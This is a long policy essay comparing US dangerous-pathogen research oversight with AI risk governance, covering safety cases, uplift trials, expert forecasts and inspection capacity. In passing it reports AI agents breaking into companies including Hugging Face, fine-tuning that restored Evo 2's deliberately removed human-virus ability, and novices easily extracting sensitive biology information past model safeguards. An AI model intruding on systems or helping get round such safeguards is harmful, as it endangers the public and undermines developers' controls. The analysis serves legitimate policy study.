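The government approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The policy has no single starting date. It gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their own review groups, and they can't send potentially dangerous proposals to an agency until their procedures are in place. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November, but even if every agency was on time, it could only have partly taken effect by then.

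It is unclear whether the agencies met those deadlines. NIH had already paused projects that might be dangerous, and its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the pause would end once the guidance and the review body were ready. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described those projects as paused.

### Supporters and critics

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to fund, however careful the laboratory. Nextgov reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave this as one of the policy's three principles. The other two were that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that they will be held accountable for doing so. The health department, HHS, promised to keep supporting research that leads to vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

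Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, praises the policy for judging the grey areas case by case, since no list could cover everything biologists might do.

Many scientists worry about how much the policy covers. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Brenna Doran, a consultant interviewed by Infection Control Today, asked which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

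Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that critics confuse studying natural viruses with making viruses more dangerous. Scientists can still study natural viruses, however dangerous. He gives the example of an Andes hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, when scientists could reassure the public because earlier research had shown that the virus spreads between people only with difficulty. He challenges critics to name a drug, vaccine or test that came from making a virus more dangerous.

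That is a good answer to people who fear a ban on studying dangerous pathogens, but it doesn't answer ASM's complaint that scientists can't tell in advance which side of the line a project will fall on. Lipsitch shares this concern even though he supports tighter controls. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he had cautiously welcomed the president's 2025 order on the subject. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply the new policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording is probably at fault if even a supporter of strict rules can't tell how strict it is.

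### Vague standards

This problem is older than the 2026 policy. The 2017 policy covered research that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticised the health department for leaving that phrase open to subjective interpretation. The 2024 policy then defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it possible but highly unlikely.

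The 2026 policy applies nearly the same definition to the phrase "has the potential", but it doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates prohibited research from research that needs a review. Suppose the experts agree that an experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a virus spread more easily. Most people would call that chance non-trivial, but some would also call it substantial. One university could therefore send the project to the review body while another rejects it as prohibited.

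A cut-off based on likelihood also does not account for the size of the harm. An experiment with a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average. Experts might still consider the epidemic highly unlikely, which would put the experiment outside the definition. The rule would then exclude a tail risk, a very harmful outcome of low or unknown probability, even though such risks are the best justification for a risk-based approach.

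RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria, which both human experts and AI systems could use to review proposals. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also bring back some of the weaknesses of a list, since a new kind of danger might not meet any of the criteria. A reasonable compromise would be for the review body to publish worked examples, as a court publishes its judgments, so that reviewers could treat similar cases alike without having to ignore an unusual one.

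### Scientists who judge their own work

Lead scientists know their experiments better than federal officials do, so it makes sense to ask them first how risky the work is. But they also want the project to go ahead, since they may have spent years on the idea and a graduate student's degree may depend on it. Even an honest scientist in that position will tend to find reasons to think the risk is small.

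The select agent rule on restricted experiments is somewhat reassuring, because laboratories often asked for approval when they didn't need it. But they had little to lose by asking, since they would probably be told they could carry on. Under the 2026 policy, admitting that research is potentially dangerous leads to two rounds of assessment and a wait of about three months, and may end in a refusal.

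The policy includes penalties and checks to balance this. Each year the review body may audit up to 25 percent of the declarations in which scientists said their work wasn't dangerous. But it doesn't have to audit any, and an auditor who reads only the application relies on the same scientist's description of the work.

Scientists who fail to recognise an unexpected danger can also lose their funding, even if they didn't lie. That gives them a reason to look carefully, but also to avoid the subject altogether. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, told Reardon that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The evidence doesn't support her claim about intent, but the policy could easily lead a cautious university to discourage such research.

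Ordinary biosafety oversight may also soon rely more on written promises. Under its draft policy, NIH would ask each institution for an assurance that it will comply, which would last four years once NIH approved it. Institutions would no longer have to send NIH a yearly list of their biosafety committee's members.

### Regulators who fear blame

After an accident, an inspector who followed a checklist can say in their defence that the laboratory met the requirements. An inspector who personally judged the project safe cannot, so officials have their own reason to avoid judging individual projects. This may have helped to keep the Select Agent Program close to its checklists.

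Officials are also more likely to be blamed for approving an experiment that causes an outbreak than for refusing one that might have led to a treatment, because the outbreak would be widely known, while nobody can identify the patients the treatment would have helped. An official worried about their career will therefore refuse too many experiments, or ask for more information until the applicant gives up.

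Each country reduces this pressure by dividing responsibility. In Canada, the laboratory writes the assessment and officials approve the arrangements. In the US, the scientist declares, the institution certifies, the review body recommends and the agency decides. This may make officials more willing to take part, but it can also let each of them assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. A law could instead protect officials who recorded honest reasons for a decision and followed the required steps. Investigators would then judge them on what they could have known when they decided.

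### Safety cases and risk reports

AI developers already assess their own projects. The most organised way to do this is to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain write safety cases for their regulators.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that its release won't noticeably increase the chance of a biological attack. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones that it can test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue the point. A developer can try to show that the model can't cause the harm, that outside controls would prevent it, or that the model will behave well even where it could do otherwise. Each argument needs different evidence. If tests show that a model can help a novice make a virus,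 the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable, and must show that its safeguards stop novices from getting that help and that thieves can't copy the model.

Like the Canadian plan, a safety case requires the organisation that creates a risk to explain how it will control that risk, and it has the same weakness. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway and did the paperwork to confirm it.

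A risk report is usually broader, setting out what a developer knows about the dangers of its models and why it considers them acceptable. In reports like Anthropic's, the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, so outside review matters a great deal.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns these habits into commitments. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for assessing severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It assesses these risks throughout the model's life and runs lighter tests at chosen points during training. By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must give the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

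Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in another way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code therefore has more force than encouragement from a funding agency. But a developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve its report before release, and it chooses its own standard of "acceptable" risk, a term at least as vague as "substantial".

California takes a narrower approach that resembles the American biologist's written declaration. Its 2025 law on frontier AI prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. That seems fairer than punishing people for failing to recognise a danger, and it gives them less reason to avoid looking for one.

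### From dangerous experiments to dangerous abilities

Developers also need to know which risks to assess. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu et al., 2025) identifies worrying abilities in AI models by starting from the kinds of experiment that biologists already consider dangerous. For example, policies have long singled out experiments that make a virus spread more easily, so a model that can identify changes to a virus that would have that effect raises the same concern. The paper gives priority to abilities that could help to cause a pandemic, and recommends testing for them before release.

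These categories are among the more useful things AI policy has taken from biology, because biologists have argued over them for twenty years. They also give testers something more precise to look for than "biological risk". They work best for models trained on biological data and help little with the other ways a general-purpose model could do harm.

The results are hard to check in practice. If a model proposes a change that should make a virus spread more easily, the obvious test is to make the virus, which is the dangerous experiment itself. Under the 2026 policy, an American university couldn't do that with federal money. Testers have to rely on safer substitutes, such as harmless viruses or past experiments whose results the model hasn't been given. A developer may therefore know that its model gives confident answers without knowing how many of them would work.

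### Why funding conditions miss most AI developers

The United States enforces its approach by threatening funding that laboratories can't easily replace. A university that breaks the 2026 policy could lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years, including money for researchers whose work is harmless. This gives hundreds of colleagues a reason to care whether a virologist fills in a form honestly.

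Frontier developers mostly have no such grants to lose. The government could instead put conditions in its contracts to buy AI services, and could copy the rule that makes universities report privately funded projects. A company that wanted to sell to one department would then have to assess all of its training runs. But the company could decide the contract wasn't worth it. Officials who need the model would also hesitate to cut off the supplier, whereas NIH can give a grant to a different university.

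Funding conditions might work better for specialised biological models, since academic researchers with public grants build many of them. The 2026 policy largely gives up that opportunity by exempting purely computational research. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because most such research is harmless and a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But it means the policy does least about the part of AI where federal funding gives the government the most influence.

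### One training run under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with no federal research money plans to train a general-purpose model using 8 × 10^25 calculations. Its last model answered novices' questions about virology well but didn't help them complete laboratory work. The company will train the new one on a large collection of virus data and on controlling laboratory robots. Its biologists think there is about a 5 percent chance that the new model will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

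Under a list-based rule with a threshold of 10^26 calculations, as in California and New York, the run is 20 percent too small to be covered. Anyone can check this in a minute, and two officials would get the same answer. But the virus data and the robots don't affect that answer. If the company removed the virus data and used the savings to train for longer, it could end up with a biologically safer model that the law did cover. The European threshold of 10^25 would cover both versions, so the result depends heavily on which number legislators chose.

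Canadian-style rules would require a licence for a run of any size, because it might produce a dangerous ability. Officials would treat the estimate of 5 percent as a reason to demand precautions, not as the test of whether the company could go ahead. The precautions could include tests at set points in training, no connection to real robots until the model passes them, and a named person with the power to stop the run. Officials might also put the most sensitive virus data on a short list with stricter controls. The main weakness is that the 5 percent comes from the company, and officials without their own experts may never find out if the true figure is 30 percent.

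The 2026 American policy, as written, wouldn't apply because the company has no federal money and is training a model rather than making a microbe. If Congress extended the same approach to private AI companies and replaced the seven biological outcomes with dangerous abilities, the lead researcher would have to declare whether a 5 percent chance was a "substantial risk". If the researcher declared that it was, the run would be prohibited. Otherwise, the company would write a risk assessment and wait up to 90 days for the review body. Its plan would have to prevent the dangerous ability from appearing, perhaps by leaving out the virus data, whereas a Canadian plan could allow the ability and control who used it.

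If a test halfway through the run showed that the model could already guide a novice, the American approach would require the company to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This duty would suit AI well because developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a company can usually resume a paused run without starting again. But the company would still have the copy that failed the test, and would have to secure or delete it before doing anything else.

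## Regulating when dangers cannot be forecast

A project assessment is no more reliable than the estimates in it. In the training-run example, officials had to work with a company's guess of 5 percent, and sometimes nobody has good grounds for any figure. In such cases, what a regulator can usefully do depends on exactly what people don't know.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes the hazard is familiar and only its probability is uncertain. Nobody can say how likely a particular laboratory is to release anthrax next year, but scientists know how the bacterium infects people and which drugs treat it. A regulator can require precautions against the known routes of escape and improve its estimate of the risk by making laboratories report accidents. If the estimate is wrong, the laboratory will have the right kind of protection but too much or too little of it.

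Experts sometimes disagree about whether a serious hazard exists. For example, they have argued for years about whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a virus. A regulator can find out which factual questions they disagree on and pay for an experiment that could settle them. This is more useful than averaging the experts' estimates, because the average would depend heavily on which experts were asked. Until the results arrive, the regulator can favour precautions that would do little harm if the optimists turned out to be right.

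Sometimes nobody has thought of the hazard. No official could have listed the relative of anthrax, for example, before scientists found it. A regulator can't test for such a hazard or ask about it on a form, but it can still require people to report surprises, keep the power to stop work quickly, and support protections that help whatever the cause, such as spare hospital beds.

A danger can move between these groups as people learn more. Since the incidents of July 2026, harm during testing has been a known hazard of uncertain probability, so a regulator can ask for specific precautions against it.

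### Can a genome show that a virus is dangerous?

The federal advisory board that warned in 2006 about blurred species boundaries also proposed that experts study whether the government could replace its list of select agents with a system that predicted a pathogen's danger from its genetic sequence. Companies had begun to make DNA to order, so a person could obtain a virus without handling a sample of it. If the system had worked, officials could have regulated a new, unlisted virus before it made anyone ill.

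In a 2010 report for the National Academies, a National Research Council committee found that predicting from a microbe's genetic sequence whether it causes disease was too unreliable for regulation. The committee ruled out a system based on such predictions for "the usefully near future". It wrote that biologists might not be able to make them reliably for decades, and possibly for more than a century.

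The committee's main reason was that a virus's genome only partly explains its ability to cause disease and spread. The committee ranked predictions by difficulty. The easiest is what a single protein does, followed by what a group of proteins does together, and then how a whole organism behaves in a controlled environment. The hardest is how two organisms will affect each other in nature. Predicting whether a microbe will cause disease and spread falls in this last category, because the answer depends on the host's body and surroundings as well as on the microbe. The committee expected that by the time biologists could make such predictions in general, they would probably also have developed an HIV vaccine and cured the common cold.

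A doctor can act on a forecast that is right four times out of five, but the law needs a definite answer, because a person may go to prison for holding an unregistered select agent. The list also depends on things that no genome contains, such as whether a vaccine exists, how the public would react to an attack, and what spies have learned about weapons programmes. Even a perfect biological forecast therefore wouldn't be enough to decide what belongs on it. The committee concluded that, for the foreseeable future, experience with an agent would be the only reliable guide to its danger.

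### A weaker response to weaker evidence

The committee did think that computers could classify sequences. A computer can recognise that a piece of DNA closely resembles part of the plague bacterium without predicting what the DNA would do, much as a person can recognise Portuguese without understanding it. Officials could use classification to clarify the existing list by stating how much of an agent's genome must be present, and how similar it must be, before the law applies.

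For suspicious DNA sequences that the law did not cover, the National Academies committee proposed "yellow flags". A central database would store the sequences along with any evidence of what they do. A researcher who noticed that a gene made a microbe more harmful could add it. If a customer ordered DNA that matched a flagged sequence, the company would contact them to check that the order was legitimate and that they knew about the concern. Expert groups would review the evidence and could clear the sequence, ask for more research or suggest a new entry on the select agent list.

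This design suits uncertain evidence because a mistake does little harm. If a flag is wrong, a scientist answers a phone call and the experts eventually remove the flag. A mistaken entry on the select agent list would put laboratories through the whole registration process unnecessarily. However, the committee offered the flags only as an idea to consider, and had not studied what they would cost or how they would affect research.

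The committee also defended the select agent list as "appropriately backwards-looking". It thought a dangerous new agent was more likely to appear first as a natural disease or a laboratory accident than as a terrorist's invention, and that officials could list it then. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take nearly the opposite view and call the programme's failure to anticipate new threats a major failing. The committee seems right about the list, because a criminal law should depend on demonstrable dangers. But the criticism still applies to the American system as a whole if it has no other way of anticipating new threats, which the flags would have partly provided.

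### Prediction and design

The committee also warned that a reliable way to predict danger would itself be dangerous. If a program could identify which changes make a virus spread more easily, officials could use it to screen new viruses, but someone else could run it on a million hypothetical viruses and make the most dangerous ones. The committee therefore opposed research meant solely to improve predictions for the select agent rules, which it expected to do only harm. It advised officials to monitor what biologists learned through ordinary research.

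The committee was somewhat reassured that if nobody could predict what a new genome would do, nobody could design one to order. It therefore considered an entirely novel synthetic bioweapon "not plausible". It worried more about people altering known pathogens or combining parts of several, which was already possible.

In 2010 biologists had just designed their first few proteins from scratch. Since then they have built genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text. Researchers used two of these models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-known phage. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests yielded 16 viable viruses with substantially new sequences. The new phages infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

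This result weakens the committee's argument that design has to wait for prediction. A designer who can generate and test many candidates needs only one that works, whereas a regulator who judges sequences without testing them has to be right about nearly all of them. Design can therefore improve quickly while regulatory prediction stays poor, so the difficulty of prediction is much less reassuring than the committee believed.

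AI has designed viable phages, but that doesn't show it can design a human plague. Scientists can test phages cheaply and safely on bacteria in a dish, whereas a human virus has to evade an immune system and pass between people, which nobody can test repeatedly in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen and an experiment confirmed that it worked. They also cite work showing that Evo 2's viable phages stayed close to known sequences.

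That closeness would help a classification system, which could still recognise the family a phage came from. Single proteins are a bigger problem. The protein model ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58 percent of its sequence with the nearest known one. A harmful protein that far from anything in the database might not match any flagged sequence. To catch it, the system would have to predict what a sequence does as well as compare it with known ones, and the committee thought predicting function was the hard part.

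### Two experiments on what AI adds

Nobody can tell from a model's parameters what it would help a stranger do. As with pathogens, regulators have to rely mostly on experience, and the safest way to gain it is to watch people attempt harmless versions of a dangerous task. The two uplift studies from February 2026 mentioned earlier did this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, with no instruction beyond safety training. The people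 judging their samples didn't know who had used AI.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

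They therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that combined results from all the tasks. It suggested that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have been a moderate hindrance. People with AI also got further through the work, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them succeeded. These results suggest that the models of 2025 probably helped novices a little but didn't make them as capable as virologists.

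In the other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved difficult biology problems on computers and did no lab work. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Using AI made the novices roughly four times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

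This study was smaller, with 57 participants, and less tightly controlled. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. A few participants found some of the questions online. But the estimated effect is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

### Why neither result settles the risk

One explanation for the different results is that novices lack hands-on skill. People in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. If hands-on skill is all that novices lack, better chatbots will change little.

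But the novices in the laboratory also received bad advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a beginner would struggle to spot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), they reported that incorrect advice was frequent and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. For example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

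This matters to a regulator because developers can correct bad advice by training a better model. It is still not evidence that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed, because the novice would also have to ask the right questions and follow the answers. In the computer study, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, and in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Only a new trial could show how much the better advice helps novices.

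Both studies also left out much of what a real attack would involve. The laboratory novices had equipment and supplies that an attacker would have to find, which may have made success easier. But they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to ask other people for help. Neither study tested what AI adds to a team of trained biologists, who would start much closer to success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

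### How experts' forecasts have fared

A trial takes so long that the models it tests are old by the time the results appear. One alternative is to ask experts to predict what newer models will do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested experts on several questions about AI. Some of its panels include "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

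For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. Most expected AI to help far more than it did. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of the novices with AI would finish, while the superforecasters' median was 16 percent.

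Experts have tended to err in the other direction on tests of the models themselves, underestimating progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although the problems change and later sets may be harder.

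In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had nearly reached that level before the survey closed in May.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who finish the laboratory tasks with only the internet | 12% | 6.6% |
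| Novices who finish them with AI as well | 27% | 5.2% |
| Best score on hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

Some forecasts have been more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a similar survey from the year before, in which the combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. But a regulator can't correct expert forecasts by always assuming faster progress than they predict, because in the laboratory trial that would have made a bad forecast worse.

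Experts also disagree widely. Parry and colleagues asked how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Estimates of when AI will outperform leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work span decades. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

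The range of the forecasters' estimates for the outbreak narrowed considerably after they learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw each other's forecasts, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That supports paying for experiments when experts disagree, though it doesn't prove that the group is now right. The forecasters also predicted that only 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, but they made that prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much the advice had improved.

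### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

When Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, but it had not confirmed this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic made the decision partly because its own trials had found that the model noticeably helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

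OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

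Astra is the strongest example in favor of this approach. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under weaker controls. The approach also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which gives it a reason to run better tests.

Claude Opus 4 is an example of this difficulty. In the laboratory trial, novices who could use it and other models finished no more often than people without it. That doesn't prove that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect and didn't include people with more training. But the safeguards may have burdened users to prevent a small danger. Filters against weapons questions can also block legitimate scientists, and nobody counts how many experiments this slows.

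The larger problem is that "cannot rule out" may soon describe every leading model. Developers used to reassure themselves with tests on which AI did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of those tests, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial. A rule triggered by "cannot rule out" would then apply to all frontier models all the time. That may be acceptable if the rule requires protection against theft, which every such model probably needs anyway, but the trigger would be a poor reason to ban a model. A regulator could keep the trigger useful by naming the specific danger and stating in advance what evidence would end the precaution.

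### Watching for early signs

A regulator can instead wait to act on a model until there are signs of danger. One such sign might resemble the pattern in the laboratory trial. Almost nobody finished, so the final results were not very informative, but participants with AI got further through the steps. If few people finished a later trial but those with AI had a larger lead than in this one, officials would have a warning before many novices could complete the work.

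Warning signs are more useful if people agree beforehand on what they would mean. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it. Under that assumption, the panel's median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Those numbers are rough, but officials could decide how to respond to such a result before anyone knew which company it would affect. They would then find it harder to explain the result away.

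This approach spares companies from adopting strict safeguards without evidence, but the evidence is slow to arrive. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. It accepts that this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

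Safeguards take time to build as well. METR therefore separates the date when a developer should start work on them from the date when it must use them. Developers could start the work at an early sign of danger and be required to use the safeguards once there is stronger evidence. But people look only for signs of dangers they have already imagined. The biology trials would not have warned anyone about AI agents that break into other companies.

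### Several defences at once

If officials can't tell which danger will arrive, they can avoid relying on any one safeguard. RAND published a strategy of this kind in August 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises it as a network of nine measures against biological attacks, each covering some of the others' weaknesses. Controls on materials and information might stop a person with little money but would hardly hinder a government. Against governments, RAND would rely on deterrence, by making an attack look harmful to the attacker and unlikely to achieve much.

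RAND also wants investigators to combine signals. If a person questions several AI models, asks different companies for DNA and buys supplies from separate sellers, each interaction may look harmless, and only someone who can see all of them can spot the pattern.

Recent experience with single safeguards supports this strategy. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on 110 such viruses. In the computer study, nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the models' safeguards.

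Several layers of protection add more when they fail independently. Three barriers that each stop nine attackers out of ten will let through one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but could let through one in ten if all three rely on the same faulty test. The laboratories that received live anthrax from Dugway took their own precautions, but on the assumption that Dugway had killed the spores. An AI developer that uses one model to answer questions and a copy of it to check the answers may have the same problem.

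Layers are also expensive, and a company may neglect its own layer because it expects the next one to work. Combining signals requires a central body to collect information about what scientists ask and buy, even though most of them have done nothing wrong. RAND acknowledges that its strategy needs new research, clearer laws and international cooperation, but it urges governments to invest early because waiting for undeniable proof of a more advanced threat would mean acting too late.

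### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, would put less effort into controlling who can develop powerful AI and more into helping society withstand its misuse. They argue that attempts to restrict the technology to a few developers will eventually fail, and may leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose mistakes affect the whole world. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks take place, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them.

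This argument is strongest for dangers that nobody has identified. A hospital with spare capacity can treat people whether their disease arose naturally, came from a laboratory or was designed on a computer, and it is still useful if no attack happens. The 2010 committee similarly thought the best protection against the unquantifiable threat of synthetic pathogens was to improve the measures that laboratories and clinics already use against new natural diseases. Britain has begun to invest in such defences. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines, the Hindustan Times reports.

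But resilience can be slow. Even if AI helps to design a vaccine in a week, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and a fast epidemic could kill a great many people in the meantime. Relying on resilience also shifts costs from the company that earns revenue by releasing a risky model to the hospitals, software maintainers and taxpayers who pay for the defences. And recovery from some harms is impossible, so preparing for it can't replace prevention where the worst case is that severe.

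Narayanan and Kapoor present resilience as an alternative to restricting development, but governments can choose different policies for different models. If a company keeps a model on its own computers, a regulator can start with light rules and tighten them if evidence of danger emerges. For a powerful open-weight model, precautions have to come before release, because afterwards governments must rely mostly on resilience.

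## Inspectors, outside auditors and the shortage of expertise

A rule that tightens when evidence of danger appears is useful only if somebody can find the evidence and is willing to report it. Government inspectors often know less than the people they inspect. Outside auditors who report bad news may lose a client, and employees of the inspected organisation may lose their jobs.

| Where the expert works | What they need to know | Who pays them | What they can compel |
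|---|---|---|---|
| Government, such as select agent inspectors | The rules, and enough science to recognise unsafe work | Taxpayers | Entry, records and interviews, backed by the power to suspend a registration |
| An outside body, such as a testing laboratory | How to test one kind of thing very well | Often the organisation under test | Nothing, unless a law or contract provides for it |
| The organisation itself, such as a biosafety committee | How people there work from day to day | The organisation | Changes to a project, as far as managers support them |

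The American system for dangerous pathogens relies on government inspectors and on staff inside each laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found no sign that the Select Agent Program outsources any of its inspections. In 2017 GAO assessed the programme against five criteria that it also uses for nuclear safety and for oil and gas. They require the inspecting body to be independent, able to see what it needs to, expert, open with information and able to enforce its decisions. The programme didn't fully meet any of them.

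### A small, busy inspectorate

In August 2017, CDC's half of the programme had 51 posts for inspectors, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. Together they had about one working inspector for every five registered organisations. The whole programme cost roughly $26.5 million in 2016, a little under $100,000 per organisation. One or two inspectors can check a simple laboratory in a day, but a large one may take ten people a couple of weeks.

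These inspectors were well qualified when they joined, but keeping their knowledge up to date was harder. CDC inspectors told GAO that they needed more training in new laboratory techniques. They and their APHIS colleagues rarely went to scientific conferences, partly because many already spent a third to a half of their time travelling and they had to compete for training money with scientists who had results to present. APHIS was so short of people that it had a security specialist reviewing ventilation systems. Several laboratories also complained that inspectors presented their own ideas of good practice as legal requirements.

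A former inspector who now works at a registered laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that people who join the CDC "lose the hands-on component" of science. One of the three former officials they interviewed said some inspectors came straight from university and started after five days of training. That is one person's account, but the agencies' own reviews also found that inspectors' skills varied.

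Expertise would go out of date much faster in AI than in biology. A biologist who left the laboratory ten years ago still knows how anthrax infects people, but an engineer who left a frontier developer in 2023 has probably never worked with anything like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A regulator that managed to hire good engineers would therefore have to keep sending them back to technical work or replace them every few years.

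### What inspectors look at

Select agent inspectors spent much of their time on easy checks, such as counting vials and comparing records to make sure that a "Rob" in one document matched a "Robert" in another. Experts whom GAO consulted said that counting vials did little to prevent theft, because a thief can take a small sample, grow more and leave the vial where it was. Stealing a model's parameters is similar in this respect, since the owner still has the original afterward.

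The programme did not check whether a laboratory's methods worked, because it considered this the laboratory's job. APHIS officials said the programme concentrated on security because an inspector can see at once whether a door has a lock, but it is much harder to judge whether people work safely behind it. They also said the programme had a mandate to focus on security and might lose its original goals if it moved too far towards biosafety. But nobody had reported a theft since 2003, and the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were accidents. Some of GAO's experts thought the neglect of laboratory methods might have contributed to them.

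An inspector can confirm fairly quickly that an AI developer restricts access to its models' parameters, much as one can check the locks on a laboratory. Assessing whether the developer's tests would reveal a dangerous ability is more like reviewing laboratory methods, and could take a skilled team weeks. Busy inspectors will therefore be tempted to spend their time on access controls.

### Surprise visits

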